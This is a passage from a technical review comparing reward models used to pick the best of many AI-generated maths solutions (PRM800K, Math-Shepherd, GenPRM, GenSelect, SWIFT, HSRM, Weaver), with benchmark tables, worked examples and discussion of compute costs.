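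The most serious limitation may be the age of the solutions. ProcessBench uses solutions by models from 2024 that answered directly, in five to nine steps on average, and many of their mistakes are elementary. Newer reasoning models write far longer texts in which they try an approach, notice a problem and start again. Wu and colleagues built OPV-Bench, with about 2,200 expert-marked solutions, to test reward models on the subtler mistakes of stronger generators. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of exactly right judgements fell from 84.7% on ProcessBench to 57.9% on OPV-Bench. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, it fell from 76.7% to 55.1%. Some of the drop arose because Wu and colleagues had experts mark mainly the solutions their own reward model was unsure about.

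Even OPV-Bench doesn't use the full reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, first condensed each text to the steps that led to the answer and removed the false starts. Hard2Verify's generators were likewise instructed to write tidy, exam-style proofs. Tidier text makes marking feasible and suits systems that discard the private reasoning before scoring, as Montgomery and colleagues did. But it leaves open whether a reward model that reads the raw text should penalize a mistake that the generator later corrects. ProcessBench's rule would count such a solution as flawed, although the final argument may be sound.

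## The case for scoring that examines the reasoning

Some reward models are far better than others at finding mistakes, and supporters of scoring that examines the reasoning expect using the better ones to lead to more correct answers. They argue that a reward model learns more from labels on individual steps than from a label on the final answer, and that it judges more accurately if it writes out its reasoning first.

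### What step labels add

When a ten-step solution ends in the wrong answer, an outcome label marks the whole solution wrong. Training then has to locate the faulty step indirectly, a problem called credit assignment. A step label identifies that step directly. Step labels help most on hard problems, where almost every solution contains a mistake and one more label of "wrong" adds little. If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, that label carries 0.07 bits of information, while knowing which of ten equally likely steps failed first adds another 3.3 bits. When every step and the final answer are correct, the two kinds of label carry the same information.

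*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used this argument to explain the results of the best-known experiment on step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and people labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. They could use "neutral" for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labelers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

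The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the researchers used 4,500 from MATH's test set, and the 500 they left out became MATH-500. They mostly chose solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because these showed where the model was mistaken. In smaller experiments, labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

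On MATH-500, with 1,860 candidates per problem, Lightman and colleagues found that best-of-N selection solved 78.2% of problems with a process reward model and 72.4% with an outcome reward model, while majority voting solved 69.6%. The process reward model's lead widened as the number of candidates grew.

The process reward model outperformed the outcome reward model without using more computation at the time of use. Both were built from GPT-4, and both read each solution once. Voting takes less computation because it skips that reading, which uses roughly as many FLOPs as writing the solutions. The experiment didn't count this extra computation. However, the result of a vote changes little by 1,860 candidates, so using the same computation to generate another 1,860 would probably have made voting only slightly more accurate.

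A weakness of this comparison is that the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times as large, while PRM800K consisted mainly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and used their large process reward model in place of human labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, varying only the labels, then used each one to select from 500 candidates. Step labels gave the best answer accuracy at every training set size, from one to 200 solutions per problem.

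The same experiment tested how much harm comes from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. One set of outcome labels came from checking the final answer, and the other came from the large reward model, which could mark such solutions as wrong. The reward model's labels gave better results than answer checking, but step labels beat both. Avoiding rewards for lucky answers therefore explains only part of the advantage of step labels.

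Lightman and colleagues also used recent school exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 candidate solutions per question. The percentages below are answer accuracy.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
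| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

On all three AP exams, the process reward model did better than voting and the outcome reward model did worse. Both models were trained only on mathematics problems, so the results are some evidence that step labels carry over to other sciences. But the samples are small, and in physics the process reward model beat voting by only two questions.

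A 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues found that step and outcome labels gave similar accuracy on school word problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this mainly to the amount of data. In their own tests, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better once they collected more of them. Easy problems also have fewer steps, which makes it easier to infer where a mistake is.

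### Labels from continued solutions

Because human labels on this scale are expensive, much of the later research has looked for substitutes. The most common is the Monte Carlo method behind Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. In the invented example below, the solution to the kennel problem adds 15 and 6 incorrectly in step 3. The problem's correct answer is 147.

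| Step | Continuations that reach 147 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 5 = 15 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | good |
| 2. 2 × 3 = 6 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | good |
| 3. 15 + 6 = 20 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | good |
| 4. 20 × 7 = 140 | 0 of 8 | 0 | bad |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is "good" if at least one succeeds. Here, one continuation corrected the wrong sum, so the hard label for step 3 is "good" even though the step is wrong.

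More continuations make this error more likely. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of recovering, at least one of four will recover 19% of the time, and at least one of eight 34% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations from LLaMA2-70B and became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Difficult problems cause the opposite error. If a step is correct but the model can finish the problem from there only 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labeled "bad".

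Despite the noise, these labels improved answer accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared Math-Shepherd with an outcome reward model of the same size, using 256 candidates per problem. With solutions generated by LLaMA2-70B, best-of-N selection reached 44.5% on MATH-500 with Math-Shepherd and 40.4% with the outcome reward model, while majority voting reached 39.4%. With DeepSeek-67B, Math-Shepherd's lead over the outcome reward model was only 1.7 points. On GSM8K, the lead ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 points across the three generators tested. As in the OpenAI experiment, both reward models processed each solution once, so scoring the steps took no more computation than scoring the outcome, but the comparison with voting did not count the computation used for scoring.

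Math-Shepherd's labels gave better results on MATH than PRM800K's human labels when LLaMA2-70B generated the solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their dataset was four times as large and its solutions came from open models similar to the generator, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. A reward model may therefore learn more from noisy labels on the kinds of mistakes its generator makes than from accurate labels on other kinds.

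A newer rule reduces the problem of lucky continuations. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labels the step "good" if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the kennel example, the rate falls from 7/8 to 1/8 at step 3, a ratio of 0.14, so the step is correctly labelled bad. The paper's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with this rule and 73.2 with hard labels, but only 72.3 with a threshold of 1.0. The researchers compared the thresholds on ProcessBench itself, so the two-point gain may be partly luck. The method also needs many more continuations, from 32 to 128 per step depending on the problem's difficulty.

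### Attempts to do without step labels

Several papers from 2026 try to avoid this sampling. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a process reward model from final-answer labels alone, on the assumption that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. The reward model gives each step a probability of error, pₜ, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the label for the whole solution. The simplest combination would be the maximum. But the last step's score can depend on the entire solution, and in trials the reward model learned to put all its information there, which made it an outcome reward model. The paper instead uses a weighted sum:

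p = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every step gets some. For three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and α set to 1, the weighted sum is 0.45, between the average of 0.33 and the maximum of 0.8. A smaller α moves it closer to the maximum.

The table shows answer accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 candidates per problem. Both reward models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and were trained on the same solutions, but one used Monte Carlo labels and the other used the weighted sum.

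| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-N, Monte Carlo labels | Best-of-N, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.2 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

The weighted sum did slightly better than Monte Carlo labels with all three generators, although it needed no continuations. Its lead over voting shrank from 12.6 points with the weakest generator to 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, with the strongest. The paper didn't account for the compute used for scoring, so it doesn't show whether voting over more solutions would have matched the smaller gains.

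The method is worse at locating mistakes. The reward model scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a model of the same size that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5. Part of the gap may come from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers reduced PRM800K's step labels to one label per solution, so that a solution with faulty reasoning counted as wrong even if its answer was right. A reward model built on Qwen3-4B and trained on these labels performed almost as well as one trained on all the step labels.

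*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also uses only labels for whole solutions. It trains the score at each token to predict the reward model's score for the finished text. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for an earlier method that used the same kind of labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on step labels and has nine times as many parameters, scored 78.3.

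*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes the final-answer labels too. To test whether step 3 of a solution contains the first mistake, the method inserts plus signs after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3. It then measures the probability that a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to those signs. The method puts several marked solutions in the same text, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A reward model built from the same language model then learns to choose the first-mistake positions that make the signs most probable. It averaged 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the language model judged each solution separately.

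The paper includes a control, a reward model with the same architecture and training solutions but with PRM800K's human labels. Each model chose among eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on three mathematics sets. The average answer accuracy was 60.1% without the labels and 60.0% with them, while pass@8 was 69.1%. All ten reward models in the comparison averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test may not be able to distinguish good reward models from bad ones, and the result doesn't prove that the labels were worthless.

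The gains were larger with more candidates and a weaker generator. With 256 candidates from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the unsupervised reward model beat voting by 6.9 points when it guided a tree search, which discards unpromising solutions before they are complete. Best-of-N accounted for about four of those points. With larger generators, the benefit was smaller and the tree search could lower accuracy. These comparisons matched the number of candidates but not the computation used to score them.

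Another approach is to choose problems whose steps a program can grade exactly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A planning program works out the best sequence of moves and gives every possible move one of five scores:

- 0 if the rules don't allow it
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, as when a box gets stuck in a corner
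- 0.5 if the player will have to return to an earlier position
- 0.75 if it is a valid detour
- 1 if it belongs to a best plan

The puzzle dataset has about 985,000 steps from nearly 15,000 problems, and making it took only ordinary processors. Using it to supplement the mathematical labels in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data improved the reward models' performance in mathematics and especially in other subjects.

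Formal proof checkers offer similar labels for mathematics. Judging a step by continuing the solution and checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to train a reward model that scores proofs written in ordinary language.

### Reward models that write before they judge

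A discriminative reward model scores a step in a single reading, however hard the step is. A generative one can first redo a calculation, test a formula on an example or run a program. GenPRM, for example, writes an analysis of each step in a solution and usually some Python code to check it. After the code runs, GenPRM processes the result and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the step is correct.

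The score is the probability of "Yes", which GenPRM can average over several assessments. With K assessments, the score for step t is

rₜ = (1/K) Σₖ P("Yes" | the solution up to step t and assessment k)

If three assessments of a step give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.6, and the step passes a threshold of 0.5. A discriminative reward model would give the same score each time, so repeating the assessment would not help.

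Zhao and colleagues needed only 23,000 training examples, based on the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the researchers first labeled each step using continuations. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote an analysis of each step and a program to check it. The researchers discarded any solution where QwQ-32B's verdict on a step disagreed with the original label, which removed about half of the solutions. They then fine-tuned three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which already wrote long reasoning, on the remaining assessments.

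| GenPRM size | ProcessBench, one assessment | ProcessBench, eight assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight assessments, the 7-billion-parameter version did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3. Whether it used less computation depends on the length of the assessments. If each is as long as the solution, a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 12% fewer FLOPs to read the solution once and write eight assessments than a 72-billion-parameter model uses to read the solution once. If each is twice as long as the solution, the smaller model uses about 65% more. Either way, the user waits much longer, because writing is slower than reading.

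Zhao and colleagues also tested answer accuracy on two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, with up to 256 candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or Gemma-3-12b-it. Best-of-N with the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM did better than majority voting and the discriminative reward models they tried. Its advantage grew with the number of candidates and the number of assessments. On AMC 2023, voting was more accurate at small token budgets and GenPRM at large ones.

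The system can also send a written assessment back to the generator, which can use it to revise its solution. A score alone doesn't identify what to fix. In tests on four sets of mathematics problems, GenPRM's criticism improved the generators' answers more than their own criticism did.

Developers have found ways to improve the training assessments without human work. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a language model write an assessment and then a critique of that assessment. The model merges the two into one text, worded as if a single writer had made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it. A reward model trained on such texts can learn to check its own judgement.

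Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a reward model to write better assessments. The model writes an assessment, a program checks the verdict against whether the solution is known to be correct, and training makes assessments with the right verdict more likely. RL Tango, a 2025 system that *LeanPRM* describes, trains a step-by-step generative reward model this way, using only outcome labels. Heimdall, the 32-billion-parameter reward model whose assessments took more computation than writing the solutions, was also trained with reinforcement learning.

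*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes such reward models as very successful when they reason at length. The method shares a weakness with outcome labels, because it rewards a correct verdict even when the reasoning is wrong. The graders in *AdvancedMathBench* that rejected bad proofs for the wrong reasons would have earned full reward under this method.

### Comparing solutions with one another

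All the reward models above score one solution at a time. GenSelect instead puts up to 16 candidates in one prompt and asks a reasoning model to pick the best. The prompt tells the model to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions between the groups, eliminate solutions with clear errors and then compare the rest. Comparing solutions may be easier than judging one alone. If two solutions give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the mistake.

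Sixty-four candidates don't fit into one prompt, so GenSelect runs a knockout tournament. It picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, then picks the best of the four winners. This takes five comparisons, while comparing two candidates at a time would take 63 comparisons in six rounds. Toshniwal and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the larger groups appear to save computation without making the results worse.

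The test of GenSelect used 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions of 2024 and 2025. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and also judged them. It read summaries of the solutions because reading the full reasoning gave no clear benefit.

| Way of choosing among 64 candidates | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a discriminative outcome reward model | 66.8 |
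| QwQ-32B, scoring each solution separately in writing | 69.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one GenSelect tournament | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B, a vote over eight GenSelect tournaments | 73.4 |
| Ceiling (pass@64) | 85.2 |

When QwQ-32B scored each solution separately in writing, it picked the correct answer to only about two more problems than voting did. With one GenSelect tournament, it got about nine more right than voting, and with eight tournaments, about 13 more. QwQ-32B had no special training for either task, so a trained reward model might do better at scoring solutions separately. The discriminative reward model did worse than voting, and Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to its training on a different kind of solution.

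The table leaves out the compute used for judging, but another experiment included most of it. It compared voting over 2N solutions with generating N solutions, running N GenSelect comparisons on them and voting over the selected solutions.

| N | QwQ-32B, voting over 2N | QwQ-32B, N solutions and N comparisons | DeepSeek-R1-0528, voting over 2N | DeepSeek-R1-0528, N solutions and N comparisons |
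|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| 8 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| 16 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 84.4 | 87.1 |

GenSelect did better in five of the six comparisons. Adding more votes doesn't seem to make up the difference, since voting over 64 solutions reached only 68.4% with QwQ-32B and 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1-0528. These results are good evidence that careful judging can be worth the computation even when the generator is strong.

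The methods' compute use is only approximately matched, because Toshniwal and colleagues counted the texts each method wrote, not the tokens, and the judge has to read many solutions before comparing them. The user also waits longer, because judging can't begin until all the solutions are finished. Part of GenSelect's accuracy may come from a kind of voting, since the judge can see how many solutions reach each answer.

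### Written reasoning or a stronger model

Reward models that write assessments are often larger or better trained than the ones they are compared with, so their higher scores may not come from the assessments. In the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on GenPRM's solutions and labels but had it answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2 with one written assessment. Most of the gain came from reasoning in words. With eight assessments, a version that only reasoned in words scored 78.8, one that only wrote and ran code scored 69.6, and the full GenPRM scored 80.5.

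Writing out the reasoning is still worth less than those 15 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the same size as GenPRM and writes no reasoning, but it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench after training on well over ten times as many examples. More training data can therefore make up for most of the missing reasoning, at least on this benchmark. GenPRM's examples were also unusually informative because they contained QwQ-32B's explanations. QwQ-32B itself scores 83.7, higher than any version of GenPRM, so GenPRM learned some of its skill from a better checker.

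Whether it is better to use extra computation on a larger model or on more assessments depends on the size of the starting model. If each assessment is as long as the solution, eight from the 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM take about as much computation as one from the 7-billion-parameter version but score 12 points lower. Eight assessments from the 7-billion-parameter version, however, score three points higher than one from the 32-billion-parameter version, again for about the same computation.

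Answer accuracy depends heavily on how strong the reward model is relative to the generator. Wang and colleagues found that a large reward model greatly improved a small generator's results, while a small reward model choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting. The 12.6-point gain with Mistral-7B in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* fits this pattern, because the reward model came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is much better at math than Mistral. A developer who has both models would do better to generate the solutions with the Qwen model. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the Qwen model solved more than 86% of MATH-500 with eight candidates, whereas Mistral reached 35.4% with 64.

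Gains are more convincing when the generator and the reward model come from the same base model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, both came from GPT-4, and the process reward model beat voting by 8.6 points, but it was also trained on 800,000 human labels. GenSelect used no labels and no second model, so its gain over voting (3.7 points with one tournament, 5.0 with eight) is a better estimate of what written judgement adds when a model checks its own work.

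## The case for cheaper scorers

GenSelect gained four or five points over majority voting, but it needed a 32-billion-parameter model to write a long comparison for every group of solutions. Supporters of scoring with less compute think most of that work is unnecessary. Some have built scorers thousands of times smaller than an ordinary reward model. Others keep a compute-intensive scorer but use it on fewer solutions or shorten what it writes.

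How much computation a lighter scorer can save depends on what it replaces. In the measurements by Montgomery and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative model added only 2% to the computation, so replacing it could save no more than that. One round of written assessments by the 32-billion-parameter model, however, took about 60% of the total. Scoring also takes most of the computation when the reward model is much larger than the generator. For example, a 7-billion-parameter reward model uses about four times as much computation to read a solution as a 1.7-billion-parameter generator uses to write it.

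### Scores from the generator's hidden states

A generator computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in each of its layers, and the vector from the last layer determines the probability of every possible next token. A reward model that reads the text receives only the sampled token. Suppose a generator working on the kennel problem writes 15 + 6 = 20. A text-based reward model has to redo the sum to detect the mistake, but the hidden states may show that the generator gave "21" almost the same probability as "20". Using the hidden states also takes little extra computation, because the generator has already produced them.

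In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether hidden states reveal mistakes. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to 3,000 MATH problems, averaged the hidden states over each solution, and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict whether the answer was correct. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, whichever layer they used. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the model solves roughly half of MATH problems on a single try. But some of the classifier's accuracy probably comes from telling hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help a system choose among solutions to the same problem.

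Their reward model, SWIFT, is almost as simple as the classifier. For each token t, it joins the vectors from all the layers into one long vector, hₜ, and computes two numbers from it. One is a reward, rₜ, and the other is a gate, gₜ, which sets how much the token counts:

rₜ = w·hₜ + b

gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + c)

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

Here w and v are lists of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The solution's score, R, is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates. If three tokens have rewards of 2, −3 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is (1.8 − 0.3 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 1.33, whereas an unweighted average would be 0. SWIFT gives especially high or low values to digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer".

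SWIFT's parameter count depends on the size of the generator. Llama-3.1-8B produces 33 vectors for each token, counting the input layer, with 4,096 numbers in each vector. SWIFT uses two weights for each number, or about 270,000 in total. The Skywork reward model in the same tests has 7.5 billion parameters, so it takes nearly 28,000 times as many FLOPs per token. SWIFT also doesn't need to store the hidden states, because each token's contribution can be added to the two sums as the token is generated.

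SWIFT learns from final-answer labels, as an outcome reward model does. Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each generator and problem set, using 6,000 problems with eight solutions each, then tested best-of-N selection on 500 other problems. The table shows answer accuracy on MATH with 64 candidates.

| Generator | Single sample | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the same solutions | SWIFT |
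|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.0 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.2 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 51.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 62.8 |

SWIFT averaged 57.5% across the three generators and 4, 16 and 64 candidates, compared with 52.9% for Skywork, the best of the other reward models. SWIFT also had the highest average on GSM8K, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and a test of code understanding.

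SWIFT had one advantage in this comparison because it was trained on solutions by the same generator to problems from the same collection. Fine-tuning Eurus-7B helps separate this advantage from the value of hidden states. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised Eurus-7B's average from 84.8% to 88.4%, close to SWIFT's 89.0%, so most of the gap came from the training data. On MATH, fine-tuning barely changed Eurus-7B's average (from 51.0% to 51.1%), which suggests that the hidden states contributed something the text did not. However, Guo and colleagues adjusted only a small set of weights added to Eurus-7B, and fuller retraining might have helped it more.

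SWIFT can be even smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, a version that used four of the 33 layers averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics sets, compared with 74.6% for the full version. A version that used only the generator's logits, the raw numbers it converts into next-token probabilities, averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork. The logits therefore contain much of the useful signal, but the hidden states contain more.

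### Reading the end of each step

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses fewer hidden states than SWIFT and a more elaborate network to read them. Its reward model, also called HSRM, takes the last layer's vector at the end of each reasoning step, which it locates by line breaks and similar marks. A solution becomes a sequence of at most 100 vectors. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, relates the steps to one another, and the reward model averages the results and converts them into one score. The network has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator.

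HSRM also has a different training objective. Best-of-N only requires correct solutions to score higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem, so training compares them in pairs. If C is the set of correct candidates, W the set of wrong ones and sᵢ the score of candidate i, training reduces

L = (1 / |C||W|) Σ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), over every i in C and j in W.

A pair in which the correct candidate scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1 adds 0.31 to the sum. Swapping the scores raises that to 1.31. Two correct candidates never form a pair, so the model doesn't have to rank one above the other. With eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, this objective gave 85.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.9% when HSRM learned to label each candidate separately. On MATH-500 the difference was within the noise.

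Li and Zhu tested HSRM with four Qwen3 generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which wrote solutions without a long private reasoning phase first. They trained it on 64 solutions per problem, then had it choose among eight candidates for each new problem from the same set. One baseline was EORM, a reward model of about 55 million parameters that learns from similar comparisons but reads the text. HSRM did at least as well as EORM in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and problem set.

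Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, was a tougher comparison for HSRM. With the larger generators, HSRM roughly matched it on GSM8K while using about 100,000 times fewer FLOPs per candidate. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B stayed ahead on harder problems, especially AIME. It had also trained on a great deal of mathematics, while HSRM had only 20 AIME problems to learn from, so the result doesn't show whether hidden states themselves are less useful on hard problems.

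To check that the signal came from the hidden states, Li and Zhu trained a text reader of similar size on the same GSM8K solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. They measured within-problem AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong solution to the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5. The text reader reached 0.52 and HSRM reached 0.71. Reading only the final step's hidden state gave 0.69. The comparison is not entirely fair to the text reader, which had no prior training on language and only 500 problems to learn from.

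Some rules that need no training and even less computation than HSRM came close to its accuracy. They include picking the shortest solution, the one to which the generator gave the highest total probability, or the one in which the generator was least uncertain about each next token. Each cell in the table gives answer accuracy with HSRM, then with the best of these rules, both with eight candidates.

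| Problem set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6 / 83.2 | 92.6 / 92.2 | 95.0 / 94.3 | 95.8 / 95.4 |
| MATH-500 | 77.3 / 76.4 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 87.0 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| AIME | 9.1 / 7.4 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 17.7 / 19.3 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 / 40.0 | 50.1 / 49.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 | 53.1 / 52.5 |

HSRM beats the best simple rule in each cell by an average of 0.6 points. This comparison favors the simple rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each cell after seeing the results, and no single rule was best in every cell. Still, a developer who has no labels could get most of HSRM's accuracy from a simple rule.

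A scorer that matches another scorer isn't necessarily good, either. With eight candidates from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, HSRM reached 56.8% while pass@8 was 87.1%. For about 30% of the problems, the generator had written a correct solution but HSRM picked a wrong one.

Generators that think at length before answering need to be scored differently. Li and Zhu ran two Qwen3 generators in thinking mode on MATH-500 and compared two versions of HSRM. One used the step endings throughout the text, and the other used only those in the final answer section, which follows the private reasoning.

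| Generator | Part that HSRM reads | Answer accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Everything | 82.0 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer part only | 83.7 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | Everything | 86.3 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer part only | 87.0 | 0.88 |

The scorer worked better when it read only the hidden states from the answer part. Those states come after the generator's corrections, while one from the middle of the private reasoning may reflect an idea that the generator later abandons. Answer accuracy rose much less than AUROC, and for the 4-billion-parameter generator the rise was smaller than the variation between training runs. This is possibly because the generator got most problems either always right or always wrong, so ranking could make a difference on few of them.

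### Distilling many scorers into one small model

HSRM and SWIFT both need access to the generator's internals. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built a small scorer that reads only text. They combined 33 existing reward models and language-model judges into a compute-intensive system called Weaver, then trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate its scores.

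The 33 scorers vary widely in quality, so a plain average gives bad ones too much influence. A developer with many labeled solutions could measure each scorer's accuracy and weight it accordingly. Weaver instead estimates their accuracy mainly from how often the scorers agree.

A simplified case shows how scorers' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose that three scorers, A, B and C, each give a yes-or-no verdict, make independent errors, and are equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions. Two scorers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If A and B agree on 74% of solutions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit all three figures. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit them equally well, so choosing between the two sets requires assuming that most scorers do better than chance.

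These estimates then determine how much each verdict counts. If half of all solutions are correct, and A accepts a solution that B and C reject, the probability that it is correct is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.49.

A simple vote would reject the solution by two to one, but the weighted calculation treats the vote as close to even. Weaver applies this weighting to 33 scorers and estimates each one's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect solutions. It uses labels for 1% of the problems to estimate how many solutions are correct and to turn numerical scores into yes-or-no verdicts. The calculation assumes that scorers make independent errors, which is only approximately true because reward models often share training data and base models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional scorer helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on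 hard problems.

They tested Weaver on 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. In the table, MMLU College and MMLU Pro are sets of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

| Way of choosing among 100 candidates | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver, 33 scorers | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
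| Distilled model, 400 million parameters | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Ceiling (pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

The full system recovered most of the gap between voting and the ceiling, but so many scorers aren't always necessary. On MATH-500, the best single reward model reached 94.4%, slightly more than all 33 together, although identifying it required knowing the correct answers. But on GPQA Diamond, the best single model reached only 58.4%.

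The distilled model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but 89% of its gain over majority voting. Majority voting averages 72.2%. Weaver improves on that by 15.5 points, and the distilled model kept 13.8 of them. The paper sometimes overstates this result as keeping 98% of the accuracy gains.

The paper also gives two figures for the computation saved, 99.97% and about 97%. The 97% figure covers generation and scoring together, and it matches the fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) for 100 solutions. The paper describes the 1.01 exaFLOPs as computation for evaluation, but it also states that the distilled model adds 0.57% to the computation for generation, which is the ratio of 400 million parameters to 70 billion. This implies that nearly all of the 1.01 exaFLOPs went into generating the solutions. Scoring then takes about 0.006 exaFLOPs, compared with more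 than 34 for the full system, so the 99.97% figure matches the saving on scoring alone to within rounding.

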